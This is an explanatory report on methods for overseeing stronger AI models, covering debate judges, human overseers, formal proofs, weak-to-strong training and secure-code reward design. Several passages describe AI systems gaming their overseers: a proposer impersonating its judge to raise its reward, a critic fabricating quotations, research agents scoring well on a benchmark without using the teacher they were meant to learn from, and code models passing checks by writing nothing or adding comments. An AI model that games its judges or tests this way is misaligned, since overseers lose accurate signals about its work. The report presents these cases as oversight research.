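Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger one's answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for its answer unopposed. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the judge's recall (the share of wrong answers it rejected) was 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points higher than with consultancy, and it rejected about as many right answers.

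In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also did less of their own checking once they had a critic. When gpt-oss-20B, a small OpenAI model, reached a correct verdict, it had done its own checking in 67–82% of cases without a critic and 16–31% with one. In the rest of the cases with a critic, it summarized what the critic said. A developer can test for both problems in advance by comparing the critic's accuracy with the judge's and reading some of the judge's reasoning.

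A single critique was enough to produce the improvement. Further rounds of argument changed almost no verdicts, and adding a second consultant instead of a critic didn't help on the programming problems.

Those experiments didn't train any model on the verdicts, so they can't show whether debate still works once a proposer learns to exploit the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this on competition mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with a weaker, fixed judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge read only the proposer's solution in one set of runs, and in the other it also read a critique written by the same model as the solution, which was trained in both roles.

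Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to write comments impersonating the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every solution. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the proposer kept most of its gains. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers.

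The gain in peak accuracy is modest. Keeping accuracy from falling after the peak may be more useful, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. *debate with self play best of n optimization* found a similar effect without training. Choosing the proposer's answers by how well they did with the judge alone lowered accuracy, and adding a round of criticism removed this drop, though the test used only ten programming questions.

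Kenton and colleagues also found that in early runs the critic wrote ever longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer ones. They solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also leaves less room to explain a subtle error. Telling the critic to admit when a solution was correct had no lasting effect, because it got more reward for objecting.

When the judge was deliberately weakened, the critic made up quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem. Letting the proposer reply made the judge more reliable, even though the proposer's replies became more manipulative too. So a reply may be worth adding when the judge is easily fooled, while a single critique may be enough for a judge that checks what it reads.

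### Experiments with human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and choose again. They recruited about equal numbers of people with correct and incorrect beliefs about the general topic. They collected 507 human judgements across all conditions.

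Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. Among people who talked with a single model that argued for one of the statements, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started lower, which explains part of this difference. Its final accuracy was still not far above the 50% that guessing would achieve, so an overseer like this would give a weak training signal.

Combining several people's independent votes after the debate did better, at 62.5%. Discussion among the judges did not help human groups, and it slightly hurt groups made up of copies of one model. In those groups, a lone correct judge switched to the wrong view more often than a lone wrong judge switched to the correct one. Carro and colleagues take this as a challenge to the idea that lies are easier to refute than to tell, though the finding is more about discussion between judges than about the debate itself.

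Debate had mixed results with model judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. When Carro and colleagues gave Sonnet a false belief about the topic beforehand, its accuracy was 13.1% before the debate and 8.1% after it. Reading both sides seems to have strengthened the judge's existing belief.

People can also be persuaded by things other than evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates selected because tricks such as jargon and extra length had swayed a model judge. They found that the tricks moved people's verdicts by 8.6 points on average towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right.

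### When the overseer knows less than the model

Debate experiments often assign a model to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who simply trusts it does badly. Real overseers are more likely to work with a model that is usually right and knows more than they do. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026) studied how well people catch such a model's errors.

They began by reanalysing an influential 2022 experiment in which Bowman and colleagues found that people chatting with a language model answered difficult questions better than either did alone. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who answered incorrectly (5.6), and people who sent none did best. This casts doubt on the experiment as evidence that people can get good answers out of an unreliable model by questioning it.

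Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of two-choice questions and guesses the others, and so scores 70%. A model is right 75% of the time on every kind of question. If the person accepts the model's answers instead of guessing, they score 85%, better than either alone, without spotting any errors on the questions they didn't know. If the questions are so hard that the person knows none of the answers, the score falls to the model's 75% and the person catches none of its errors.

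The reanalysis doesn't prove that people did this, since harder questions may also lead to longer conversations. In a second test, about long stories that participants didn't have time to finish, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people answered difficult questions while chatting with GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time alone. Half of them had no other help and were right 69% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting GPT-3.5's answer. The other half also saw the model's arguments for both options, a very short form of debate, and were right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the model's own accuracy.

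The second experiment gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, the participants saw GPT-4's answer and knew that such answers were usually but not always right. They spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also got a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research.

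GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants without the guidance were right 74% of the time and those with it 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. The guidance made people less willing to accept GPT-4's correct answers but no better at resisting its wrong ones. Experts later reviewed the guidance for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong and judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

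In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Many said they had found nothing to contradict it. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to **confirmation bias**, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes.

An overseer who searches an answer for errors and finds none can reasonably become more confident in it, but how much more depends on the share of errors the search would expose. If the answer has a 75% chance of being right and the search would expose 80% of errors, finding nothing raises that chance to 94%. If the search would expose only 10% of errors, the chance rises to just 77%. A non-expert who spends 20 minutes on a question about surgery may expose a share much closer to 10%, while feeling as if it were 80%.

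An overseer who knows less than the model is likely to approve an answer confidently after failing to find a flaw in it. Where possible, developers should hide which answer the model favours until the overseer has judged the arguments. They should also compare any form of assistance with simply accepting the model's answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had helped human judges more than hearing a leading model argue for the answer it had chosen. Carro and colleagues' later experiment doesn't provide such a test, because it assigned the single model a side instead of letting it choose.

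These experiments used old models, non-experts and simple forms of help, so stronger critics or more knowledgeable overseers might do better. The questions also had only two possible answers, whereas an overseer reviewing a program or a proof can sometimes confirm a flaw directly.

### Measure the gain in recall

The most direct test of a critic is whether overseers catch more failures with it than without it. A developer can randomly assign overseers to work with or without the critic, give both groups the same amount of time, and have them review a mix of good outputs and outputs with known flaws. The known flaws can come from datasets of planted flaws or from thorough checks of outputs that passed.

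The flaws should include whole types that the critic never saw in training. New examples of familiar types aren't enough, because a policy in training may abandon the failures that the critic recognizes and keep the ones it doesn't. Suppose the results are:

| | Without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|
| **Recall on flaw types from the critic's training** | 40% | 75% |
| **Recall on other flaw types** | 40% | 45% |
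| **Good outputs flagged** | 2% | 6% |

The second row is a better guide than the first to what will happen once the policy has adapted, although the critic looks very successful in the first. If 30% of outputs are bad and all the flaws are of unfamiliar types, the critic raises recall by five points but lowers flag precision from 90% to 76%. Even the recall gain is uncertain, because with 400 flawed outputs in each group, its 95% interval runs from about −2 to 12 points.

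The developer should also calculate how well overseers would have done by accepting every objection from the critic. If accepting everything gives the same recall and no more false flags, the overseers aren't adding anything, and the critic's mistakes go straight into training. The developer should repeat the whole test during training, because the policy is then learning to get past the overseer and the critic together.

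## Find evidence of success from another source

A critic can help the overseer catch more failures, but it gives no reason to prefer one passing output over another. In the earlier example, even ideal training with a KL penalty left five good answers for every three missed failures. To change that ratio, the developer needs some way to recognize success.

The other source of evidence doesn't have to recognize every success. In that example, with λ at 0.25, 35% of the trained model's outputs were missed failures. If another source can certify one good answer in three, and a certified answer earns a reward of 2 instead of 1, missed failures fall to about 3% of outputs. But the certificates have to be reliable. If the source also certified one missed failure in 18, missed failures would make up 11% of outputs.

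### Formal proof

The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. Computers had checked trillions of zeros without finding an exception, but these checks could only have refuted the hypothesis, not proved it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-found proof written in Lean. At 17 million lines, it was too long for anyone to review by reading, but the Lean community certified it as correct a day later.

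*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Checks with two separate tools showed that the code proves exactly the intended formal statement, and several independent proof checkers accepted the proof. They ran on an inert copy, so malicious code in the original could not have influenced them.

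The software could not judge whether the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis. People had to judge that, but they only had to examine a short statement and the definitions behind it instead of 17 million lines. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the work of writing it more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

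Formal proofs can also provide a reward for training. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a model's most common answer to a problem counted as correct only if a Lean proof confirmed it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained with the true answers. These proofs were less reliable evidence than the Riemann proof because software translated each answer into Lean, and only 84.5% of the accepted answers were right.

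### When the formal statement is wrong

A proof checker will certify a proof even if the formal statement it proves isn't what anyone meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, warns that AI-generated Lean code needs further tests before anyone relies on it. OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers the month before, many of them with Lean code. According to a passage from the post that theHigherGeometer (2026) shared on Mastodon, the code for about 38 of the 290 theorems that have it doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code proved the full conjecture, but a reader who saw that the code was accepted could easily have assumed it did.

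*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) checked five widely used collections of Lean problems for such mismatches. Its automatic checks raised 4,833 warnings across 13 versions of the collections, which contain about 10,000 problems. Some warnings are false alarms, and the same problem can appear in several versions, so the total is not a count of errors. For 398 of the warnings, the software proved that there was a defect. More than half of these came from ProverBench, a collection of 325 problems, where the checks found 199 unsound axioms. If a file takes a claim as an axiom, a model can "prove" the claim by citing it.

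Some statements were **vacuous**, meaning that their assumptions contradict each other. A theorem about every number that is both below 3 and above 5 is true whatever its conclusion, because no such number exists. Other statements left out part of the problem, such as a request to find when two quantities are equal. Lean's arithmetic can also change a statement's meaning without any visible mistake. For example, with natural numbers, Lean evaluates both 2 − 3 and 2 / 0 as 0.

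If the formal statement is weaker than the intended one, a model in training can earn the reward without solving the problem, which is a missed failure. An AI system called Aristotle found a trivial proof of the formal version of one of Paul Erdős's problems, and nobody had noticed until then that this version was too weak. If the statement is false, no attempt can succeed. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements and gave both versions to two models. Neither model proved any of the originals, but one proved three of the corrected statements and the other proved two.

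Models can find flaws in the checking software too. Versions of Lean before 4.20.0 could report success for a proof that Lean's core had not verified, and at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Independent checkers and a ban on extra axioms close such gaps, but they don't help when the problem is misstated.

Language models can help find misstated problems, though they raise many false alarms. On a test set of 92 problems, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the known mismatches between the original wording and the Lean version, but only 24% of its objections were correct. Someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean still has to decide each case.

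Formal proof also works only for goals that someone can state formally. Developers can prove that a program meets a precise specification, but there is no formal statement of what makes a business plan sensible.

### Transfer from checkable tasks

Without a formal statement, a developer can train the model on related tasks where success is easy to recognize and rely on it to behave the same way on the real tasks. When the training tasks are easier versions of the real ones, researchers call this **easy-to-hard generalization**. For example, a developer might train on short programs with complete tests and then use the model to write long ones.

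The training confirms success only on the short programs, where a model that tries to write correct code earns the same reward as one that tries to satisfy the tests. The two models behave differently on long programs with incomplete tests, and nothing in the training favours the one that tries to write correct code.

**Weak-to-strong generalization** concerns a learner that is more capable than its teacher. Burns and colleagues introduced the standard experiment in 2023. A weak model labels examples, and a strong model trains on those labels, errors included. The weak model stands in for a human overseer and the strong one for an AI that knows more than the overseer does. The result is the **performance gap recovered**, or PGR:

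PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the student's score after training on true labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 81% and the best possible score is 90%, the PGR is 0.7. A student can outperform its teacher because it may already have the relevant knowledge, so imperfect labels are enough to show it what the task is. This is more likely when the teacher's errors are random, because a capable student can learn to reproduce systematic errors.

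*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) used AI agents to search for better ways to train the student. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies was better. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five more days.

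One of the agents' less intuitive methods, which achieved a PGR of 0.75, used the student's knowledge to decide which labels to trust. It scored labels higher when they matched the labels of examples the student already represented as similar, then trained only on the highest-scoring half.

The gains carried over unevenly. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on judging mathematics answers and 0.47 on judging programs. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on programs. The programming task also tested easy-to-hard generalization, because training used easy to medium problems and part of the test used harder ones. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, one of the agents' methods improved the score by only 0.5 points, which could be chance. The researchers tried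 only this method, with a simple way of reading the model's preferences, so a more thorough attempt might do better.

The 0.97 also depended on true labels. The agents never saw them, but they could submit predictions without limit to a server that held the labels and returned the PGR. Some found ways to score well without using the teacher. One relied on the most common answer to a mathematics problem, which was usually right, and another ran the programs it was supposed to judge. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

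A developer who can't recognize successes on the real task can't run such a search, or even calculate a finished model's PGR. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for alignment research. The developer can measure transfer on the hardest tasks that experts can still check, but has to assume that the pattern continues on harder ones.

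### A small amount of expert judgement

Sometimes experts can recognize a good output but don't have time to judge the hundred thousand or so that training may require. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studies how to train with fewer expert judgements. The expert writes a detailed assessment of each sampled output. A second model, the proxy, learns to grade in the same way and then supplies the reward during training.

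The developer has to keep retraining the proxy because the policy learns to exploit it. After a while, the proxy's scores keep rising while the expert's fall. In the version that worked best, the developer pauses the policy's training at regular intervals, has the expert assess some of its latest outputs, and trains the proxy on those assessments.

Ye and Benton give an approximate condition for a training step to help:

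change in expert's average score ≈ η · E[*R*_expert · *A*_proxy]

Here *R*_expert is the expert's score for an output, *A*_proxy is the output's advantage under the proxy, η is the learning rate, and E is the average over the policy's outputs. A step helps as long as outputs with higher proxy advantages also tend to get higher expert scores. This is only a rough guide, because the expert's scores fell in some later rounds even though the proxy and the expert still partly agreed.

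The method was tested on two tasks. In the first, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned first experiments for alignment research proposals, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The table shows how much of the possible improvement each approach recovered, where 100% is the result of having the expert grade every output.

| Task | How the proxy learned from the expert | Gap recovered | Expert judgements needed |
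|---|---|---|---|
| **Stories** | Not at all | 8% | Only to decide when to stop |
| | Grading guide in its prompt | Up to 35% | 50 times fewer |
| | Light fine-tuning | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer |
| | Heavy fine-tuning | 100% | 3 times fewer |
| **Research plans** | Not at all | 39% | Only to decide when to stop |
| | Grading guide in its prompt | About 35% | 30 times fewer |
| | Fine-tuning | 100% | 10 times fewer |

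For the research plans, a grading guide was no better than leaving the proxy unchanged, so the gain came from fine-tuning. The written assessments mattered more than the scores. On the stories, a proxy trained only on scores became misleading within 200 steps of every refresh, while one that learned only from the written assessments did as well as one that had both.

The savings are large, but the remaining work is considerable. The lightest fine-tuning used for research plans started with 3,000 assessments and added 1,500 at each refresh. If a human expert needed an hour per plan, the first 4,500 assessments would take about two and a half years of full-time work.

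It isn't clear how much expert labeling a developer can avoid by choosing carefully what the expert sees. Ye and Benton tried picking the outputs on which the proxy was least consistent or disagreed most with the expert, and neither method did better than picking at random. Gupta and Joshi describe a different kind of training, in which a model treats its own most common answer as correct. Providing true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the problems were well chosen, but not when they were chosen at random.

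All of this assumes that the expert's judgement is right. Ye and Benton say they are concerned with cases where people can still supervise a model but can't keep up with its output. Their expert was a stronger language model, Claude Opus 4.5, and its scores defined success. A high score for a research plan therefore means that the model read the plan and rated it highly, and nobody ran the experiment. If an expert systematically approves one kind of bad plan, the proxy will learn to approve it too, and each refresh will reinforce the error.

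### What a person has to recognize

Each source of evidence depends on human judgement at a different point:

| Source | What a person must recognize | When |
|---|---|---|
| **Formal proof** | Whether the formal statement says what was meant | Once for each problem |
| **Transfer** | Success on the training tasks, and on some of the real tasks to test the transfer | Before and after training |
| **Expert feedback** | Success on the real task, in a sample of outputs | Repeatedly during training |

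Formal proof requires the least human work when the statement to be proved is short and can be reused across many attempts. If each task needs its own long specification, checking the specifications may become as hard as checking the outputs.

Expert feedback requires someone who can confirm success, so its value depends on why the overseer can't. A specialist with a week may be able to tell whether a proof is right when a reviewer with ten minutes can't, and then the specialist's judgements are worth distilling into a proxy. If the specialist can't tell either, the developer would be training the proxy on judgements that only show the specialist found no error.

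Of the three, a developer can attempt only transfer when nobody can state success formally or recognize it in an output. The evidence that transfer worked is then indirect. The developer should keep training on the overseer's flags, since a failure the overseer can demonstrate on the real task is also evidence that the transfer has failed.

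## Apply the steps to code security

A claim that a program is secure covers every input, order of requests and configuration, so testing can refute it but not confirm it. An exploit refutes the claim with an input or a series of requests that makes the program do something it should never allow. A clean test run, scan or audit shows only that the check found no problems.

### Flaws that survived years of review

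On October 21, 2026, the PHP project fixed two critical flaws in the programming language behind a large share of websites. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes both. In the memory-limit flaw, a request that ran out of memory at the wrong moment left half-built data that PHP later treated as valid. In the stale-pointer flaw, a fatal error left PHP pointing at memory from a request that had already ended, and a later request could use that memory. Under the right conditions, an attacker without an account could run code on the server.

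People had noticed signs of the memory-limit flaw years earlier. In *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities*, Calif, a security firm that found the flaw, describes a user's 2020 report that long variables could exhaust memory and leave temporary files behind. In 2024, a PHP developer saw signs of the deeper problem while fixing an issue from an external audit. Work stalled because nobody could turn the problem into an attack and the security team couldn't agree on a fix. These correct but undemonstrated flags led to much less action than the exploit that followed.

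Calif began its own audit on July 30, 2026, expecting to find nothing critical because others had already run extensive AI-assisted audits. Within days it had found what it needed for an attack. It reported the flaw on August 11, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but thought knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model.

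When two reviewers find the same flaws, the capture–recapture formula implies that few remain. That would have been misleading here, because on November 19 PHP patched seven more critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete fix for the October pair (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

Years of reviewing a project also provide little assurance about its newest code. In July 2026, a researcher at Searchlight Cyber used GPT-5.6 Sol to find two flaws in WordPress that together let an attacker without an account take over a default installation. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) calls the combination the first critical flaw of its kind in WordPress's core in nearly a decade. But according to Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell*, only versions released since December 2025 had it, so earlier reviews had never covered it.

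### What each kind of check catches

A developer can choose among several sources of flags, and each has its own blind spots.

| Check | What it catches | False flags | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Functional tests** | Code that doesn't do its job | Few, if the tests are sound | Misuse that no ordinary user would try |
| **Attack tests** | A known attack that still works | Few, since the attack visibly succeeds | Attacks that nobody wrote a test for |
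| **Static analysis** | Known dangerous patterns in the code | Varies widely | Flaws for which the scanner has no rule |
| **Fuzzing** | Crashes and memory errors | Few, though some crashes are harmless | Flaws that cause no crash, and states the test set-up never reaches |
| **Human or AI review** | Any flaw the reviewer understands, including missing rules | Often many | Flaws the reviewer doesn't think to look for |

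Static analysis reads a program without running it, so it is practical to use on thousands of outputs. Measurements of its accuracy disagree. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) compared the scanner CodeQL with manual inspection on 40 programs, half of which CodeQL had flagged. It found a flag precision of 95.0% and a recall of 90.5%, or one false flag and two missed failures. The recall depends on half the programs being flagged. If CodeQL flagged only one program in ten, with the same error rates among flagged and passed programs, its recall would be about 51%.

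*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) found worse results. People judged 39% of the programs vulnerable and CodeQL flagged 20%, so it caught at most about half of the vulnerable ones. Another scanner, Semgrep, flagged 40%, but its results matched the human judgments on only 65% of programs. A scanner can therefore flag about the right share of programs while misclassifying many of them. People checked each program for only one type of weakness, so some they judged secure may have had other flaws.

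Some flaws are outside a scanner's scope. *SOSecure* (2025) reports that its CodeQL evaluation could not cover logic errors, misconfigurations or side channels (which leak secrets through clues such as timing).

Reviewers can look for these flaws, but someone has to sort their reports. PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities between July 1 and mid-October 2026 and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Those counts show how much checking a stream of flags can require, but they don't give the flags' precision, since a duplicate can be correct. In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, Daubois (2026) says a team member reads every report and tries to reproduce it before giving a verdict.

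### Turn one flaw into a rule

PHP also has more than 20,000 test files, a fuzzer, and automated runs with AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors in a running program. None of them had found the stale-pointer flaw. Bergmann (2026), in *The wrong crash*, traces this to differences between the test set-up and real servers. For example, the fuzzer sent each process only one request, but a stale pointer does no harm until the same process handles a second. The memory allocator used with AddressSanitizer also didn't free leftover memory after a clean request, so there was no invalid pointer to detect. Repeating the same tests would not have found the flaw.

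Bergmann wrote down a rule that a correct build must always satisfy. Once a request is over, nothing that outlives it may point into its memory. A program can check this without knowing where a bug is or what output to expect. Bergmann's tool makes a chosen memory allocation fail, waits for the request to end, and searches the surviving memory for addresses that PHP has just released. It can then replace each stale address with one that causes a crash when used, which shows whether a later request uses that address.

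Bergmann first confirmed that the check could distinguish the vulnerable versions of PHP from the fixed ones. Two weeks after the October release, it exposed a new flaw in PHP's time-zone code with a severity of 9.2 out of 10. The rule covers a class of flaws, but the check can report only violations that occur while it runs.

### How often working code is insecure

Benchmarks of AI-written code run functional tests and security checks on the same programs. *BaxBench* (2025) tested 11 models on writing the server side of web applications, using 392 tasks that pair 28 scenarios with 14 frameworks. Even the leading models rarely wrote code that was both correct and secure. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 real feature requests that human programmers had once implemented with a vulnerability. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet produced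 working code for 57% of them but secure code for only 11.8%. Giving hints about the vulnerability didn't solve the problem.

Newer models still have this gap. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) turned each of 150 real vulnerabilities into three tasks: filling in a function, writing whole files, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The instructions never mention security. Hidden tests check whether the code works and then attack the running program. The researchers accepted a set of tests only if the attack succeeded on the original vulnerable code and failed on the repaired version.

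Six models produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was also secure for 25.1%. Four models repeated the tasks with one added sentence asking for secure code:

| Model | Working | Working and secure | Working and secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
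| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

The reminder made three models' code much more secure and hardly changed how often it worked. So part of the problem is that models can write more secure code but don't unless prompted to.

The share of attempts that were both working and secure depended heavily on the type of weakness. Without the reminder, it was 34.3% for memory errors, which careful programmers prevent with checks inside the code they are writing, and 0.7% for leaks of private information. Preventing those leaks requires a decision about who may see what, which the instructions didn't include. Scores for private information stayed near the bottom even with the reminder.

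Wu, Ge and colleagues deliberately favoured difficult cases, so these percentages don't estimate how much ordinary AI-written code is vulnerable. On 48 tasks in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 wrote code that both worked and was secure 86.7% of the time. In that study, asking for security raised the share of secure programs from 87.1% to 91.2% but lowered the share of working ones from 94.2% to 88.8%. The 25.1% figure for Fable 5 may still overstate how many of its programs were secure, because a program can pass attack tests for one known flaw and contain a different one.

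### What training on security flags does

An empty program passes every security test. In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) trained a model with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 if its response passed CodeGuru, Amazon's static analyser, and 0 if it was flagged. The model learned to write no code. They then gave the full reward only to responses that contained code, and 0.8 to refusals, since the model also had to learn to decline malicious requests. Under that rule, writing code earns more on average than refusing only if the code has more than an 80% chance of passing. The training also included ordinary programming problems with functional tests, and the final model could still write working code.

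CodeGuru flags a limited range of failures. It has 131 documented checks for Python, while the public catalogue of software weaknesses lists 943 types.

Earlier methods lost functionality in less obvious ways. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) examined two methods that retrain the model, one that steers its choice of tokens, and one that rewrites the prompt until a scanner finds no vulnerabilities. These methods often removed the vulnerable lines along with the feature those lines provided, or generated code unrelated to the task. When asked to create files containing random numbers, one steered model returned some imports and an empty function. Previous evaluations missed these failures because they measured security on one set of tasks and functionality on another.

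Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, tried to prevent this with a method called SecCoderX. A language model judges whether each program is secure, and the reward also depends on how closely the program resembles what the original model would have written:

reward = format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity)

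The right format is worth 1. Security is worth 2 if the program passes and 0 if it is flagged. Length is worth 1 if the program is about as long as the original and −2 if it is far shorter, and similarity runs from 0 to 1. A vulnerable program of normal length gets 2, and a secure program of normal length with a similarity of 0.9 gets 7.8. An empty program in the right format gets −3.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on CyberSecEval, one of two security benchmarks. The last column is the average functionality score when insecure programs count as zero.

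| Training | Judged secure | Functionality | Functionality of secure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 54.3% | 32.0% |
| ProSec | 69.3% | 25.7% | 16.1% |
| SafeCoder | 67.9% | 39.4% | 24.3% |
| SecCoderX | 69.4% | 56.5% | 37.3% |

All three methods improved security by a similar amount, but the two older ones made the model less useful than before training. A language model graded functionality on this benchmark. On the other, which runs real tests, SecCoderX raised the last measure only from 32.9% to 34.3%, and functionality fell by four points.

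The security judge is far from one-sided. Across four benchmarks, its flags averaged 59% precision and 81% recall. If half of the programs were vulnerable, it flagged more than half of the secure ones. It also checks only for the type of weakness each prompt was meant to provoke, so rewarding similarity to the original program can preserve any other flaw it had.

A model can't learn from a scanner that raises no flags. In a pilot for *SecureCodeRL* (2026), the scanner Bandit flagged none of the programs, so they all got the same security reward.

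Models could also learn to satisfy a check without fixing the flaw. When Wu, Ge and colleagues built their benchmark, they found that many existing security tests searched the source text, and that adding particular comments could sometimes pass them. They replaced these tests and confirmed that vulnerable code still failed the new tests after they pasted in the repair as comments. Developers can test a scanner the same way before training on its flags.

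### Work through a file-upload handler

Suppose a developer is training a model to write file upload handlers for a website. Many of its handlers save each file under the name the user supplied. In a file path, `..` means the folder above, so a user who names a file `../../config.php` can write outside the upload folder. This flaw is called path traversal, and a static scanner flags it.

The developer first checks the flags by uploading a file with such a name to 200 flagged handlers on a test server. If the file lands outside the folder in 196 cases, flag precision is 98%. To find what the scanner misses, the developer plants flaws of several kinds and has a security tester spend a day on each handler in a sample that the scanner passed. The next table gives the estimates and what would remain if training removed the flagged handlers. For simplicity, it counts every flag as correct.

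| Handler | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Path traversal that the scanner flags** | 40% | 0% |
| **Path traversal that the scanner misses** | 5% | 8.3% |
| **Other security flaws only** | 33% | 55% |
| **Rejects every upload** | 2% | 3.3% |
| **Secure and working** | 20% | 33.3% |

The scanner catches 89% of path traversal flaws but only 51% of all security flaws. Training makes good handlers more common, but 63% of handlers still have a security flaw, down from 78%.

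Some of the missed handlers might delete `../` from each filename only once. A user can get around this with `....//config.php`, which becomes `../config.php` after the deletion. If the scanner accepts any handler that edits the filename, it will always accept these. Negative-only training could then make this flawed fix the model's main answer if it starts out more common than any single secure solution.

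The developer can add a functional test that uploads an ordinary photo and downloads it again, to catch handlers that reject everything. Similar tests for each requested feature catch handlers that became safe by dropping that feature. The developer can also add a rule like Bergmann's, that an upload must not change any file outside the upload folder. A test with the disguised filename would then expose the shortcut even if nobody anticipated how the handler edits names.

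Before adding these tests, the developer might see no flags on 3,000 new handlers. The scanner's 89% recall no longer applies to these handlers, because 8.3% of them still contain path traversal and the scanner misses all of it. After adding the tests, the developer knows that the handlers that pass can store and return ordinary files, and that the attacks tried so far fail. The developer still doesn't know whether strangers can upload files, whether one user can overwrite another's files, or whether the server will run an uploaded program.

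The contents of a file can be dangerous too. In one of Wu, Ge and colleagues' tasks, Kimi K3 wrote a service that imports uploaded archives. The service passed all 14 functional tests and 33 checks that the model wrote itself. But it read the files with a parser that lets their contents determine which kinds of object the program creates, and it failed all four attack tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted parser and passed. A scanner that looks only for path traversal would have given all three services the same result.

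### What a verified component certifies

Proof can replace some of this testing when the developer can state a requirement exactly. One requirement for the handler is that the function that builds the file path either rejects or returns a path inside the upload folder for every filename it receives. A proof would cover every disguise, including those nobody has thought of. But a function that rejects every filename also meets this requirement, so the developer also has to specify which names it must accept.

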